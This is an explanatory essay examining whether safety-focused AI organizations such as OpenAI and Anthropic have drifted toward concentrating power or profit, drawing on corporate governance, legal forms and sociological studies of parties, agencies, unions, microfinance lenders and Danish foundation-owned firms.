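# How Safety-Focused AI Organizations Drift Toward the Power They Were Founded to Check

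## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Several of today's best-known artificial intelligence (AI) organizations exist because their founders feared that a few unaccountable people would control advanced AI. Critics now say that some of these organizations hold that control themselves, or work for the companies that do. The charge is usually called "mission drift".

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is the standard example. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others started it as a nonprofit in December 2015. They were reacting to DeepMind, an AI laboratory founded in 2010 and bought by Google in 2014. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016* quotes Musk's worry that DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can do most of the work people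 do. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) said it wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible" and meant to build value "for everyone rather than shareholders".

Eleven years later, OpenAI is one of the few companies that could end up with the control its founders feared. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) still warned against a future in which "a small handful of companies" control superintelligence, and acknowledged that OpenAI had become "a much larger force in the world". OpenAI's size alone doesn't prove that anyone betrayed its founding aims.

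A court nearly examined the matter in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, who had left OpenAI after the other founders refused him more control, argued that the company had abandoned its nonprofit mission when it took billions from Microsoft and created a for-profit arm. (He runs a for-profit rival, xAI, which makes him an awkward advocate for this argument.) In May 2026 a jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (Murray and Andhov, 2026) points out that the jurors never ruled on whether OpenAI had strayed from its founding purpose.

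Two other labs matter almost as much. According to Built In's company profile *Anthropic*, Dario and Daniela Amodei and five colleagues left OpenAI in 2020 because they doubted its commitment to safety, and the next year they launched Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Google DeepMind, Google's merged AI division, belongs to an ordinary public company. All three are frontier labs, meaning companies that train the most capable models. The accusation is also made against the nonprofits that watch the labs by testing models, grading companies' promises or campaigning, and against the public and private bodies that write the technical standards for safe AI. For these overseers, the better word is "capture," which means coming to serve the interests of those they oversee.

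### Three meanings of drift

Mission drift is a lasting gap between what founders set an organization up to do and what it does, whether or not its stated purpose changes. Management scholars disagree about where that gap lies. In *Anchors Aweigh*, Grimes, Williams and Zhao define drift as a break that outsiders perceive between an organization's actions and its image, and they argue that it can benefit an organization by helping it adapt. Varendh-Mansson, Wry and Szafarz (2020) replied in *Anchors Aweigh?* that earlier work had treated drift as slow, unintended and often recognized only in retrospect. They asked what separates drift from a change of strategy if deliberate changes also count. Defining drift by perception has another drawback for the AI case, because a company that hid its change well enough would not count as having drifted. The critics are complaining about what companies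 do, even though that is harder to observe than reputation.

Even so, people who say that a lab has drifted may have any of three histories in mind.

In one version of the claim, the organization's purpose itself changes. For example, a charity tests village wells for free until bottling firms offer to pay for the same tests. The trustees rewrite the charter to cover "water services", and within a few years the charity stops testing village wells. Critics who tell OpenAI's story this way point to its tax filings, which Gioino (2026) compares in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. In the 2023 filing, the mission referred to AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the 2024 filing, it was only to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Ebrahim, the management professor who noticed that "safely" was missing, connects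 the change with OpenAI's turn toward profit in *Does AI serve society or shareholders?*. OpenAI says the words changed "to serve the same goal".

The missing "safely" is weaker evidence than it looks. The word entered the filings only in 2022, although earlier versions did mention "safe AI technology". The supposedly new sentence is also almost identical to the definition of OpenAI's mission in its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, where a pledge to build "safe and beneficial AGI" came directly after it. The other deletion seems to be stronger evidence. OpenAI stopped describing itself as free of the need for financial return, a description that no longer fits a company with investors to repay.

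In the second history, the purpose stays the same and the organization gathers power in its name. Suppose a cooperative opens a seed bank so that no merchant can corner the valley's wheat. When neighbouring banks run short of money, it buys them to keep their seed away from the merchants, until every farmer in the valley needs the cooperative's consent to plant. Its founding text never changes, so comparing mission statements would not reveal the problem. Anthropic's legal purpose has also hardly changed, so anyone who accuses it of drift has to show it in what the company does. Willison (2026) looked through its incorporation papers and found that the 2021 version spoke of the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", while the current wording is "the long-term benefit of humanity".

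The third history involves no drift, because the founder planned to gather power from the start. Suppose a harbour pilot privately tells two friends that whoever inspects the ships will end up running the port. The next week the pilot founds a society for safe navigation, and ten years later the society runs the port. Only private words from the time of founding could establish such a plan. OpenAI's early correspondence became public through the lawsuit, but it doesn't settle whether there was one. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that, if advanced AI was coming anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first", which either fear or ambition could explain.

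### Boards, duties and legal forms

Most disputes about drift come down to who may decide what, and so to a few legal terms.

An organization's board of directors appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and it approves the largest decisions. Emails that OpenAI has since published show what a safety-minded founder might want from a board. In November 2015, Altman proposed that the bylaws require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise "the safety of humanity".

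Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act for someone else's benefit rather than their own. In an ordinary company, they owe it to the company and its shareholders. A nonprofit has no shareholders or other owners. It may earn a great deal of money, but its directors may not take a share of the earnings, and they owe their duty to the charitable purpose and the people it is meant to benefit. OpenAI applied this idea as broadly as possible when it wrote in its Charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Humanity cannot sue to enforce that duty, so Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, part of a campaign against OpenAI's plans to restructure, appeals to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the state officials who protect a charity's purpose on the public's behalf.

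The public benefit corporation (PBC) sits between the two forms. It is a for-profit company whose shareholders may get rich, but its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit named in its founding certificate. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the result as "legal latitude". Directors who hold back a profitable but risky model have a legal defence if investors complain, though they will usually have one for releasing it too, since there are no fixed weights for balancing these interests. Anthropic did not think the form was sufficient, so it added a trust, whose members have no financial stake, to elect most of its board. OpenAI's business has also been a PBC since October 2025 and is controlled by the original nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation.

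### Profit and power

Accusations of drift tend to mix the complaint that an organization has come to care mainly about money with the complaint that it has come to decide things other people should have a say in. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, made both in Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026). He said that what drives the industry is not love of humanity: "It's power." A few paragraphs later, he blamed "the corrupting influence of large piles of money".

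The academic literature on drift deals mostly with money. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use "amoral drift" to mean the tendency of market pressure to make a company abandon its social commitments. A Harvard Law Review article, *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, suggests that OpenAI "may already have drifted substantially" in this way. Microfinance is the textbook case of drift toward profit without power. Lenders that set out to serve the very poor began making larger loans to better-off clients, and Muhammad Yunus, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for his work in the field, accused several of them of mission drift, as Grimes and colleagues recount.

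Power without profit is less familiar, but examples are easy to find. In 2017 OpenAI's executives feared that Musk "could become a dictator", a fear that would have made sense even if Musk had stood to earn nothing. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, describes shares that separate power from profit. One special share, which belongs to a company that the co-founders control, carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and no right to any money. Another class, held mainly by business partners, has the same claim on profits as ordinary stock but normally no votes.

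Confusing the two leads to plain errors. Gioino wrote that OpenAI's nonprofit Foundation had given up "74% control" of the business, because it kept 26% of the shares. But shares of this kind determine who gets the money. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation still appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time. The percentage doesn't show whether the Foundation would use that right against the company's wishes. The two problems also need different remedies. A limit on investors' returns would do little to reassure someone who worries that a handful of executives will decide how the most capable systems behave.

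### Four tests

How could anyone tell whether a particular organization has drifted? Four tests help, and none is enough alone.

One approach is to go back to what the founders said they feared, which judges an organization by its own standard rather than its critics'. OpenAI's founders feared a single dominant company, and in 2018 OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over a different fear, about safety, but Anthropic has since adopted the fear of concentrated power too. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces the constitution in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave. The constitution lists among the worst possible outcomes an illegitimate seizure of power by a group of people, "including Anthropic employees or Anthropic itself".

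Drift is hard to identify because founders usually have more than one aim. Varendh-Mansson and colleagues argue that observers lose any clear reference point for drift when an organization claims that its aims support each other. Anthropic fits this description closely. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), its founders hold that it can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and commerce. If that is so, almost any growth counts as loyalty to the mission, and observers can't use the founders' statements to show that it is drift.

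The next test is whether anyone can now stop the organization. It should be possible to name a person or body that can, and they should be independent enough to act. On paper OpenAI does fairly well. Not For Private Gain's *November update*, from a campaign with no reason to favor the company, confirms that the Foundation can halt the release of a model. Yet at the restructuring all but one of the Foundation's directors also joined the board of the business whose releases they could halt, with a promise that a second would leave that board within a year. At Anthropic the trust elects most directors, but the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the share rules as allowing founders and employees together to overrule it. People outside the labs have less power. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which measures AI governance against political theories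 of legitimate authority, finds that people affected by a lab's decisions have no means of contesting them, and that labs define safety, judge their own compliance and interpret the results. When nobody has used a power to stop the organization, it is hard to tell whether no occasion arose or nobody dared.

Another test is what the organization has given up for its purpose at a loss to itself. According to the same study, the labs invested more in safety than any law required, but if safety also attracts customers, as Anthropic's founders expected, a purely commercial firm might have made much of that investment too. A refused contract is better evidence. Anthropic rejected Pentagon terms that allowed "all lawful use" of its models because it wanted to rule out mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* reports that the Pentagon blacklisted the company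 and rivals took the terms. The refusal is strong evidence against a drift toward profit but much weaker evidence against a drift toward power, because Anthropic, rightly or not, was insisting that a private company keep some say over what an elected government's military may do.

The last test is to compare these organizations with firms that never had their founding purpose. If Anthropic or OpenAI acts just as Meta would in its place, the founding ideals have made little difference. If all of them loosen their promises at about the same time, competition explains the change better than betrayal does. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute, compares Google's conventional corporate form with the structures of OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that all three companies resolve any tension "in favor of financial interest". Google is an imperfect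 control because DeepMind, its AI lab, also professes to build AI for humanity's benefit. Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek are better controls, since the Future of Life Institute lists both as plain for-profit companies in its July 2025 comparison of seven developers.

Scorecards make such comparisons easier. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies' policies for handling dangerous capabilities. It gives OpenAI zero for governing bodies beyond the board of directors because OpenAI's policy mentions none, although a nonprofit has overseen the business since 2019. The grade covers only the policy document, so conduct has to be checked separately. Scorecards also can't rule out that a lab with a safety mission has led its rivals to copy its precautions. In that case the mission has worked, even though the comparison shows no difference between them.

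## What happened to earlier organizations with a public mission

AI labs are too few and too young for comparisons among them to show much. Political parties, public agencies, charities and unions have longer records, and sociologists have studied since before the First World War why these organizations end up doing things their founders would have rejected. Each explanation depends on conditions that an AI company may or may not meet.

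### A party and its officials

The oldest explanation comes from Robert Michels, a German sociologist who belonged to the German Social Democratic Party (SPD) from 1902 to 1907. Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) calls the SPD the first socialist party in the world with a million members. The SPD wanted to make Germany democratic and claimed to be run democratically itself. Michels argued in a 1911 book that a small group of officials ran the party, and that every large organization would come to be ruled by a few. He called this the "iron law of oligarchy".

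*Oligarchy* (Michels, 1966), a reprint of extracts from the book, starts with a practical problem. Ten thousand people cannot meet in one hall or settle every dispute in person, so they send delegates. At first they control the delegates closely. Italian farm workers once required their representative to get every member's signature before negotiating over wages. As the work gets harder, delegates have to know some law and speak well in public, and members can no longer choose them by lot or rotation, as early English unions had done. The party begins to train specialists and pay them. Of the 141 people who attended the SPD's school for officials in 1910–11, 101 already worked for the labor movement or found jobs in it straight afterwards.

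After some years in office these officials know things the members don't, and dismissing them would hurt the party more than keeping them. They can then win arguments by offering to resign. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialists in the Italian Chamber of Deputies resigned their seats in a dispute with their own rank and file over the general strike. Voters re-elected all but three of them. Michels thought a leader's power came mainly from being indispensable, whatever the party's rules on recall and dismissal.

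A party run by a few people could still pursue its original aims. In *Robert Michels, the iron law of oligarchy and dynamic democracy*, Drochon reconstructs Michels's account of how it drifts from them. Once the officials live off the party, its survival starts to matter more to them than anything it was meant to achieve. Michels later used this to explain why socialist parties failed to oppose the First World War even though their doctrine required it. They couldn't defy the national states because they depended on those states for their existence. He thought most of the officials meant well, and he didn't accuse them of corruption.

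Michels's iron law of oligarchy is less absolute than its name suggests. Drochon notes that the German text says "tendency to oligarchy" where the English translation says only "oligarchy." Michels also knew the German Social Democratic Party mainly from Marburg, a university town where the few members were used to deferring to educated men like him. His mentor Max Weber, who read the book before publication, objected that domination runs in both directions. For example, a shoemaker has power over a customer who can't make shoes, but the customer also has power over the shoemaker, who needs to be paid.

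A more serious problem with using the SPD as a case of drift is that most of its members seem to have wanted what its leaders did. The leaders departed from the party's program by giving up revolution for better wages and working conditions. Michels saw this only as betrayal because he assumed that workers were revolutionary by nature.

Much of the first half of this argument doesn't apply to an AI company, because employees and users never elected the founders and there is no internal democracy to lose. Growth could even spread power more widely, as Drochon argues about parties built around a charismatic founder, where a bureaucracy may bring more people into decisions than the founder did. The point about indispensable leaders does apply, and a need for capital probably makes it stronger. If investors have put in billions because they trust one chief executive, a board that wants to dismiss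 that person has more to fear than the SPD's members did.

### Partners who come inside

Michels looked for the cause of drift among an organization's own staff, while Philip Selznick found another cause in the allies it takes on. In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), he studied the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency that Congress created in 1933 to build dams, generate electricity and develop a poor region of the American South. The agency had powerful enemies and needed allies in the valley, so it handed much of its farm program to the state agricultural colleges and their networks of local advisers, who were close to the Farm Bureau, which lobbied for better-off farmers.

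Selznick called what followed co-optation, in which an organization takes outsiders or opponents into its leadership to secure their support. The colleges' support helped the TVA protect its electricity program, but their people now helped make the agency's policy. The TVA dropped its plan to keep a wide belt of land around its reservoirs in public hands, and it sided with the colleges against other federal agencies that were trying to help poor tenant farmers. David Sills, in the sociological half of *Voluntary Associations*, describes the result as a deflection from some of the agency's major goals. Selznick distinguished this from purely formal co-optation, in which the newcomers get titles and committee seats but no influence, so the organization need not change course.

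*Power Plays*, a later reanalysis of the TVA's creation and early years, emphasizes conflicts within the New Deal and what its publisher calls "ruthless domination". If this account is right, some of what Selznick described as a gradual surrender of purpose resulted from a fight between factions that had disagreed about the purpose from the beginning.

His mechanism requires an organization that cannot survive without someone else's consent, and a partner strong enough to ask for a say in its policy in return. A company that must raise billions of dollars every year depends on such consent even more than the TVA did. It is less certain that its investors would ask for a say in policy, since a large investor can protect its interests by contract and may not want a say in anything else.

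### Means that become ends

Goal displacement happens when a means becomes the end an organization serves. In Michels's account, the means was the party itself. For Merton (1957), an American sociologist writing about government offices, it was the rule book.

Merton argues that an office demands strict devotion to its rules because it works well only if its staff behave predictably. The staff come to treat the rules as absolute and forget what they are for, so they cannot adapt when a case arises that the rule-makers never imagined. He concludes that the habits that make the office efficient in general make it useless in that case. His example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen had applied for American citizenship, which required five years of continuous residence. Officials held that the expedition had interrupted his residence, although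 he had traveled on an American ship to a base in territory that America claimed. The naturalization bureau replied that it could not presume to treat the base as American soil.

Merton also describes the kind of workplace that produces such people. Employees expect to keep their jobs for life and rise by seniority, so they gain little by competing and a good deal by staying out of trouble. Their clients cannot go elsewhere. Hardly any of this describes a frontier lab, where staff change employers often and customers can easily switch to a rival. The closest parallel might be a safety team that completes every test on its list without asking whether the list still covers the danger. But critics accuse the labs of turning growth from a means into an end, and Michels explains that change better than Merton does.

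A polio charity shows what can happen when the goal itself disappears. The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, whose fundraising campaign was the March of Dimes, raised $560 million in twenty years, according to Time's *Foundation Fight*. It spent $34 million of that, about 6%, on research that helped to produce the Salk vaccine, and much of the rest on patient care. On April 12, 1955, the day the vaccine's success was announced, reporters asked the foundation's head, Basil O'Connor, what it would do next. According to an oral history held by Columbia University, he answered that mental health was the country's greatest problem and that the foundation was thinking of moving into it. It chose other diseases instead, and by 1967 it was concentrating on birth defects.

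The speed of O'Connor's answer lends some support to the cynical view that he had an organization and was looking for a purpose for it. Sills, who studied the foundation just before the vaccine ended polio as a major threat, took a kinder view. He predicted in 1957 that it would adapt successfully because its volunteers had already made it more than a single-purpose charity, and he reported in a later survey that it had. The sociologist Peter Blau called this the "succession of goals". An organization that has reached its goal needs a new one to keep its people and justify its existence. The new goal may be a good one, and in this case babies with birth defects were better off because the foundation stayed open.

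The polio case is a poor match for AI in one respect. The foundation had visibly finished its job, but the goal of "ensuring that AI benefits humanity" can never be completed, so a lab never has to announce a new one.

### Imitation and dependence

The explanations so far concern one organization at a time. DiMaggio and Powell (2000), in *The iron cage revisited*, first published in 1983, asked why organizations in the same field come to look alike. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity*, the idea came partly from Powell's students, whom he used to see rush into the bathrooms in colorful clothes before job interviews and come out dressed for business.

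The paper describes three ways organizations become alike, and the post *We ask...why there is such startling homogeneity of organizational forms and practices* quotes the description in full. In the coercive process, governments or other powerful bodies demand certain forms, and organizations adopt them to seem legitimate. In the mimetic process, managers who don't know what works copy organizations that appear successful. In the normative process, people with the same professional training carry the same habits from one employer to the next. All three can affect people who sincerely want to be different. A founder who sets out to reform a field hires its experienced staff and deals with its regulators and funders, and within a few years the new organization resembles the others in the field.

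DiMaggio and Powell name vague goals, uncertain technology and dependence on a few central sources of money as conditions for organizations becoming alike. AI labs meet all of them. But the theory was never mainly about competition. Powell (2023) begins a 75-word summary of the argument by asking how fierce competition is and how strongly it selects for performance. Competition among frontier labs is intense, so they may become alike simply because those that differ lose. Two labs that hire the same researchers, buy the same chips and publish similar safety policies would fit either explanation.

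Pfeffer and Salancik (1978) argued in *The External Control of Organizations* that whoever supplies what an organization cannot do without, such as money or materials, gains influence over it. Their two case studies, of Israeli managers and American defense contractors, both deal with control by governments. In *Resource Dependence Theory*, Davis and Cobb (2009) state the core idea that A has power over B to the extent that A controls something B values and cannot get elsewhere. Two organizations can have this power over each other, as when General Motors relied on Fisher Body for car bodies and Fisher relied on General Motors to buy them.

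Managers try to limit their dependence, and the theory ranks their options by how much each one constrains them. They can look for a second supplier, or grow so large that others depend on them. They can join an association, form an alliance or sell a minority stake. They can also offer the supplier a seat on the board, which is Selznick's co-optation used as a deliberate tactic. The most drastic option is a merger. Managers want survival and room to act, and Davis and Cobb remark that in this account "power often trumped profits". Of the classic theories, only this one directly predicts drift toward power. Even without greed, an organization that fears its suppliers has a reason to become big enough to ignore them.

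The original evidence consisted largely of correlations between whole industries, which may not hold for single companies. For instance, it appeared to show that competitors often shared directors, although American law had banned the practice since 1914. This was because the official category for chemicals grouped together companies that didn't compete, such as Dow, drug companies and the makers of Revlon cosmetics. Executives had also largely stopped putting suppliers on their boards by the 1990s, since directors owe loyalty to the company and a supplier's representative also owes loyalty to the supplier. The basic claim about power still holds, and it should apply more strongly as capital needs rise and the number of possible suppliers shrinks.

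### Unions that broke the pattern

The International Typographical Union, which represented printers in the United States and Canada, is a famous counterexample to Michels's claim that members of large organizations always lose control. *Union Democracy*, by Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman (1956), describes how the union's two permanent internal parties ran candidates against each other, and how incumbents regularly lost and left office.

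The authors looked for what the printers' union had that other unions lacked. It had formed from strong local unions that kept much of their independence. Printers worked odd hours and spent their free time with other printers, in clubs that the leadership didn't run, so an opposition could organize and find candidates. Sills notes that leaders of other unions cling to office because they dread having to "go back to the bench". The printers' leaders had much less reason to dread this, because a printer earned nearly as much as a union officer, in a trade that people respected.

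Lipset still concluded that most unions could not meet the conditions for democracy most of the time, and that workers were usually better off with a dictatorial union than with none. Internal democracy had kept the leaders of the printers' union answerable to the members, but it could not protect the union from automation, which destroyed the trade. In the 1980s what remained of the union merged into a larger one.

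In *Breaking the Iron Law of Oligarchy* (2000), Kim Voss and Rachel Sherman asked whether an organization that has stagnated can recover. They interviewed organizers and staff from fourteen union locals in northern California. After decades of mainly looking after existing members, some of these locals had gone back to recruiting new ones with aggressive tactics, while others had changed little. Three things set the revived locals apart. A political crisis, such as a lost strike or a scandal, had brought in new leaders. Some of those leaders had been activists outside the labor movement and saw its decline as a reason to do things differently. The national union also pushed for change by providing money and staff, and occasionally by taking over the local.

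Voss and Sherman showed that unions can reverse their conservatism, and that part of the push came from the national union. Readers often cite this as proof that oligarchy can also be reversed, but a local that the national union has taken over may be more faithful to the labor movement's purpose even if it is less democratic than before.

Small organizations are generally better at keeping their mission. *Avoiding bureaucratization and mission drift in associations*, by Rothschild, Chen and colleagues, reviews research on nonprofits that have avoided both bureaucracy and oligarchy. Most are local associations, though a few are national, and they tend to give every member a say in decisions. Their example offers little guidance to an organization whose work requires thousands of employees and an enormous data center.

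The printers had an organized opposition, and the Californian locals had a national union that was willing and able to intervene. Neither outcome depended on the leaders' good intentions. Equivalents are hard to find inside a company. Resignations are a real threat to an AI lab, but employees who own shares have a financial reason to want the company to grow. A board could do what the national union did if it were independent and had replacement leaders available.

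### Enterprises that live on revenue

Unions rely on members' dues, but the AI companies sell products, so their closest counterparts may be social enterprises, businesses that pursue a charitable aim through trade. *The governance of social enterprises* (Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair, 2014) divides them into two types according to who pays and who benefits.

In an integrated hybrid, the paying customers are the people the mission is meant to help. For example, when a bank lends to poor villagers, each loan earns interest and, if all goes well, helps the borrower. In a differentiated hybrid, the customers and the beneficiaries are different people. A company might sell training courses to executives and spend the profit on teaching street children. The first type drifts by moving to customers who can pay more, or by charging its existing ones too much. The second drifts by neglecting the activity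 that earns nothing. Executives who dislike their course will complain and leave, while the street children bring in no money and have no say, so only the executives put pressure on the company when time or cash runs short.

AI labs like to describe themselves as the integrated type, since every useful answer from a chatbot benefits the person who paid for it. The description fits their mission of spreading AI's benefits. On safety, however, a lab is a differentiated hybrid, because most of the people a dangerous model would harm are not customers, and many of them have never heard of the company. The theory implies that an observer should look at what happens to safety research and cautious release decisions when money is tight.

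Microfinance banks, which lend to the poor, are the only mission-driven businesses that researchers have measured in large numbers. The best-known is Compartamos, a Mexican lender that began as a nonprofit and charged poor women very high interest. When it sold shares to the public in 2007, its existing owners received more than $400 million. Critics saw this as proof that microfinance had put profit ahead of its mission.

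In *Microfinance Mission Drift?*, Roy Mersland and Øystein Strøm (2010) tested whether the microfinance industry as a whole had drifted from its mission. They used eleven years of data on 379 lenders that specialized agencies had rated, across 74 countries. Their main measure of drift was average loan size, on the reasoning that richer clients borrow more. They also checked whether lenders were moving from group loans to individual ones, from the countryside to cities, and away from women. They found no general drift. Across the industry, average loans had not grown, and lenders had not shifted toward individual or urban lending.

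However, lenders that earned more profit per client tended to make larger loans, and so did lenders with higher costs per client. A lender that spends a lot on each loan has to make bigger loans to cover the expense, even if nobody there wants to get rich. Mersland and Strøm concluded that the best way for lenders to keep serving the poor was to become more efficient.

*Financial performance and outreach*, an earlier study of 124 lenders in 49 countries by Robert Cull, Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Jonathan Morduch (2007), had somewhat less encouraging results. Among banks that lent to individuals, the larger ones served fewer poor clients and fewer women. This pattern was much weaker among those that lent to groups of neighbors who vouched for each other. A lender's method of lending seems to have mattered as much as how commercial it was.

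Loan size is also a rough measure of mission drift. Beatriz Armendáriz and Ariane Szafarz (2011), in *On Mission Drift in Microfinance Institutions*, pointed out that the average can rise without any drift. A borrower who repays a small loan usually qualifies for a larger one, and a lender may take on some richer clients to pay for serving the very poor. A flat average, in turn, doesn't prove that no individual lender drifted.

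Hiring also mattered at the two Bolivian lenders that Battilana and Silvia Dorado (2010) compared in *Building Sustainable Hybrid Organizations*. One hired experienced bankers and experienced social workers, who soon fought each other. The other hired young people with little experience in either field and trained them in its own way, and it had far less conflict. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they may be relevant to a lab that hires many executives from ordinary technology companies.

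Frontier labs need far more money than any of these lenders did. A bank for the poor can stay small and do its job well in one province, but frontier labs say their mission requires scale. If high costs push even village banks toward richer customers, the cost of training a leading model should put much more pressure on a lab to do the same, though no one has measured this effect.

### Companies owned by foundations

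Denmark has the longest experience with the arrangement OpenAI chose, in which a nonprofit controls a large business. Foundations there control Carlsberg, the shipping group Maersk and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. The founder or the founder's heirs gave the controlling shares to a foundation, and nobody can take them back. A public authority supervises the foundation and must approve changes to its charter.

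Foundation-owned companies turned out to be about as profitable as others, although economists had expected them to perform badly because no owner stands to get rich from running them well. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen et al., 2018) found that they also borrowed less, changed their managers less often and lasted longer. About 60% survived for forty years, compared with roughly 10% of other companies.

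Some of that gap must come from which companies foundations receive. Founders seldom give a failing company to a foundation, so the foundation-owned group starts with firms that have already succeeded. It is hard to tell how much of the gap this explains.

Henry Hansmann and Thomsen avoided the problem by comparing foundation-owned companies only with each other. In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), they followed 113 of them from 2003 to 2008 and scored how clearly each foundation was separated from its company, for instance by whether the same people sat on both boards. Companies with more separation were more profitable, and the link held up under various statistical checks. This is directly relevant to OpenAI, where nearly all the Foundation's directors also joined the board of the business. Hansmann and Thomsen argue that separate boards help a foundation act like a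 demanding owner, but their data don't show whether separation also helps it protect a purpose that costs money.

The Danish foundations have rarely had to be that kind of guardian. Many have charters that name the company's health and independence as a main purpose, and they fund gifts to science or culture from its dividends. The company's growth doesn't conflict with either aim. OpenAI's Foundation might one day have to stop its company from releasing a profitable product, and the Danish foundations' long record of success is no guide to how it would act.

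The Danish record is more useful on capital. The Carlsberg Foundation's charter once required it to own more than half of the brewer's share capital, which limited how much money Carlsberg could raise by issuing new shares. In 2007 the foundation changed the rule so that it needed only a majority of the votes, and the next year Carlsberg sold new shares to help pay for its part in the takeover of the British brewer Scottish & Newcastle. Novo Nordisk's foundation holds a little over a quarter of the capital and about three-quarters of the votes. So a nonprofit can keep formal control of a company for decades while outsiders supply most of the money. But Carlsberg's foundation gave up part of its protection when the company wanted to make a very large purchase, and brewers need much less outside capital than frontier labs do.

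### Cases chosen because they drifted

Scholars and journalists study the organizations that turn up in discussions of drift because something went wrong in them. Selznick didn't pick the TVA at random, and few people would have written about Compartamos if it had gone on making small loans at modest rates. The same is true of Ben & Jerry's and of the regulators who came to serve the industries they regulate.

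Suppose that two hundred charities start in the same year and twenty of them drift. Researchers write up fifteen of the twenty, but only five of the 180 that stayed on course. Drift will appear in three-quarters of the published cases, although the true rate is one in ten. Adding more famous cases won't help, because they are selected in the same way. Sills saw this problem in his own field. He compared four associations, two that had adapted to a changed world (the YMCA and the American Red Cross) and two that had not, and warned that such case studies could not establish when organizations adapt and when they fail.

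The exceptions also have a selection problem. Lipset and his colleagues studied the printers' union because it was so unusual, so the case proves that oligarchy isn't inevitable but doesn't show how often members keep control. The microfinance studies come closest to a base rate, because they cover hundreds of lenders whether or not anyone had accused them of anything. But even these studies include only lenders that survived long enough, and were respectable enough, for an agency to rate them.

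Survivorship bias may distort the AI cases most of all. An AI lab that turned down every investor who wanted influence would probably have fallen behind by now, so a comparison of frontier labs includes only those that accepted such investors. Researchers could find out how often such companies drift by following a group of mission-led firms with similar capital needs from their founding, including the ones that failed, but no such study exists.

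## Why founders who feared powerful AI chose to build it

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic feared the technology they set out to build, and both groups gave much the same argument for building it anyway:

1. Someone will build powerful AI whether or not we do.
2. It matters who gets there first.
3. A careful developer with one of the best models can influence how everyone else builds AI, through its research, its example and the laws it argues for.
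4. So careful people should build it.

No one at either company seems to have written out the argument in quite this form. OpenAI's founders made their case piecemeal in emails that became public through Musk's lawsuit and are collected in *OpenAI Email Archives*. The closest thing to a short statement is in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which says that if powerful AI is "coming regardless", it is better for safety-minded labs to be among the leaders.

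### Would someone have built it anyway?

In May 2015, Altman first proposed the project to Musk in an email that began by asking whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He answered "almost definitely not" but gave no reasons. Two years later, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave some. He wrote that neural networks, the technique behind today's AI, had been the right idea and had only lacked fast enough hardware, which he expected to improve tenfold every year for the next four or five years. If he was right, one lab's decision to stay out would change little, because others would soon have the chips to do the same work.

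In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the technology critic Dave Karpf disagrees, arguing that nothing about AI's future is inevitable because regulation changes what is profitable to build. He and Altman could both be right. Altman asked whether AI could be stopped, but a founder also needs to know how soon it would arrive without the new company. Suppose Google working alone would have built it in 2045, and competition brings the date forward to 2030. AI was still coming anyway, but the world would have fifteen fewer years to prepare.

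Anthropic's chief executive now sees great value in much shorter delays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress and argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it well. He also defended his earlier opposition to a pause, writing that researchers could have learned little about dangerous models from the weak ones available in 2023. He compared this to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. This is a reasonable defence of moving fast early on if safety research was the only use for the time, but legislatures could have used it too, and they didn't need a capable model to start.

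Amodei still considers it infeasible to stop AI altogether. But if leading companies can slow its development, they can also speed it up, so a founder deciding whether to join them can't treat the arrival date of powerful AI as fixed.

### Who gets there first

The founders worried that the wrong people would build AI first, people who might be careless or might use it to rule everyone else.

OpenAI's founders wrote mostly about the danger that someone would use AI to rule. In February 2016 Musk told Greg Brockman, another co-founder, that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". According to Axios, DeepMind's Hassabis was more interested in curing diseases and making scientific discoveries. In June 2015 Altman had suggested that a foundation own the technology and use it for the good of the world, with five people deciding what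 that meant when it wasn't obvious. He proposed Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar, Dustin Moskovitz and himself, and Musk agreed to all of it. The plan would have given four technology billionaires and Altman the final say over a technology they wanted to keep out of a few people's hands, though it isn't sinister, since any nonprofit needs a board.

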